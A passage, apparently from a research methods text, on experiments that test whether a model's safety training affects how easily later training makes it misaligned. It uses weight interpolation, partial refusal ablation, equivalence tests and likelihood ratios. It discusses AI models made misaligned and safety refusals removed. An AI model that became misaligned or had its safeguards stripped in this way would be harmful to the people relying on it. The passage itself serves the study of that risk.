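| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 43 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 28 | 28 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 43 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 20 | 20 |

The first two explanations predict the same result at λ = 0.5 and very different results at λ = 1. An experimenter who tested only the first three versions could hardly tell them apart. Even testing all five versions would hardly help if capability rose steadily with λ, because both explanations would then predict a straight line. A result like the "capability" column would be more convincing if the mathematics series also became more susceptible as its capability rose.

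Concluding that the result favours neither explanation requires its own equivalence test. If the experimenter decides beforehand that a slope of less than 8 points is too small to matter, and then measures a slope of 1 with a standard error of 2.9, the 90% interval runs from −4.2 to 6.2, which lies within the margin. With only one seed per version, the standard error would be about 5.1 and the interval would be too wide to support any conclusion. The result would also favour neither explanation if the random series were as steep as the alignment series, because moving the weights at all would then be enough to change susceptibility.

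### Why two edits are better than one

All five versions depend on a single alignment vector from one round of safety training, so any peculiarity of that vector affects every run, even when the misalignment training is repeated with three seeds. A second kind of edit, such as partial refusal ablation of the safety-trained model, gives a more independent test. The coefficients λ and α aren't comparable, so the experimenter should match the two series by starting refusal rate, for example at 90%, 60% and 30%.

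Suppose susceptibility would rise with alignment in 90% of such experiments if the effect is real, and in 20% if there are only side effects. One rising slope is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the effect is real. Two rising slopes from edits with independent side effects are 0.81/0.04 ≈ 20 times as likely. If both edits had exactly the same side effects, the ratio would stay at 4.5.

The true figure probably lies in between. Interpolation also scales everything else the model learned from the safety data, such as style and answer length, while ablation can lower mathematics scores or make a model more optimistic. But both edits lower refusal, which may change the starting misalignment rate, so they are open to the same floor effect. Directly trained versions would provide a further check. Liu and colleagues recommend using mixtures to find promising settings and retraining only at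 those, which here could mean training one extra model at λ = 0.5.

Disagreement between the edits would also help identify the cause. If susceptibility rose along the interpolated series but stayed flat along the ablated one, the cause would more likely be something other than refusal that the model learned in safety training. If it rose only along the ablated series, the cause would more likely be a side effect of ablation.
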